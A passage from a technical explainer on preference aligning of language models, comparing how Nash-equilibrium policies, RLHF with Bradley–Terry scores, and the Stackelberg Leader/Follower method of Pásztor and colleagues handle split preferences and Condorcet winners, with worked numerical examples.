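| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 40% |

More people prefer B to all other options than prefer C to all others, but the policy gives C four times as often. If the first group grew beyond 50%, A would become the Condorcet winner and the policy would always give A.

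The penalty can make the policy give more than one response even when there is a Condorcet winner, but it can't match every split. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives them equally often, and a share p of people prefer the first. At the equilibrium,

log(probability of the first / probability of the second) = (p − 1/2) / τ

A penalty of τ = 0.247 reproduces a 60–40 split. But with the same τ, a response that 90% prefer appears only 84% of the time, and one that everybody rejects still appears 12% of the time. With a smaller penalty, such as τ = 0.01, the response that 60% prefer appears more than 99.99% of the time. RLHF with Bradley–Terry scores would match any split between these two responses if its penalty were 1, because the difference between their scores is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of people who prefer the first. So matching the split doesn't require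 a preference model, and using one can make it harder.

Errors in the preference model add another difficulty. The *Statistical Impossibility* paper cites later work by Shi and colleagues (2025) on whether game-theoretic methods still choose Condorcet winners and avoid responses outside the Smith set when the preference estimates are noisy.

### The Stackelberg alternative

A policy that mixes responses can give two people different answers to the same question, which is undesirable where consistency matters. Pásztor and colleagues avoid this with a Stackelberg game, in which one policy, the Leader, responds first. A second policy, the Follower, sees that response and tries to give one that people prefer. The Leader therefore chooses the response that does best against the Follower's strongest reply.

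Without a penalty, neither player needs to randomise. The Follower sees the Leader's actual response, so the Leader gains nothing by randomising. With the three groups above, the Leader chooses A because it loses by the least, 55 to 45 against C. B would lose to A by 70 to 30, and C would lose to B by 75 to 25. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Leader chooses it.

The Follower can also offer a user alternatives. After A it suggests C, after C it suggests B, and after B it suggests A. A user who keeps rejecting answers therefore sees all three within three attempts. Three independent draws from an even mixture would miss the user's favourite about 30% of the time.

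Pásztor and colleagues train both policies at once, with the Follower learning faster so it can keep up with changes in the Leader. In their experiments, the Follower's responses beat those from RLHF and Nash learning, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The Follower also improved responses from models it hadn't trained with. Its advantage comes partly from having a first draft to improve, so these results don't show that moving in turn produces a better single answer.

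The Leader's rule is the "minimax" voting rule mentioned earlier, and it can choose a response that loses to every other. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 65% of the time, and all three beat d 55% of the time. The Leader chooses d, because its worst defeat is 55%, compared with 65% for each of the others. The von Neumann winner gives d zero probability. The Follower would replace d with one of the others, but a user who sees only the first response would get d.
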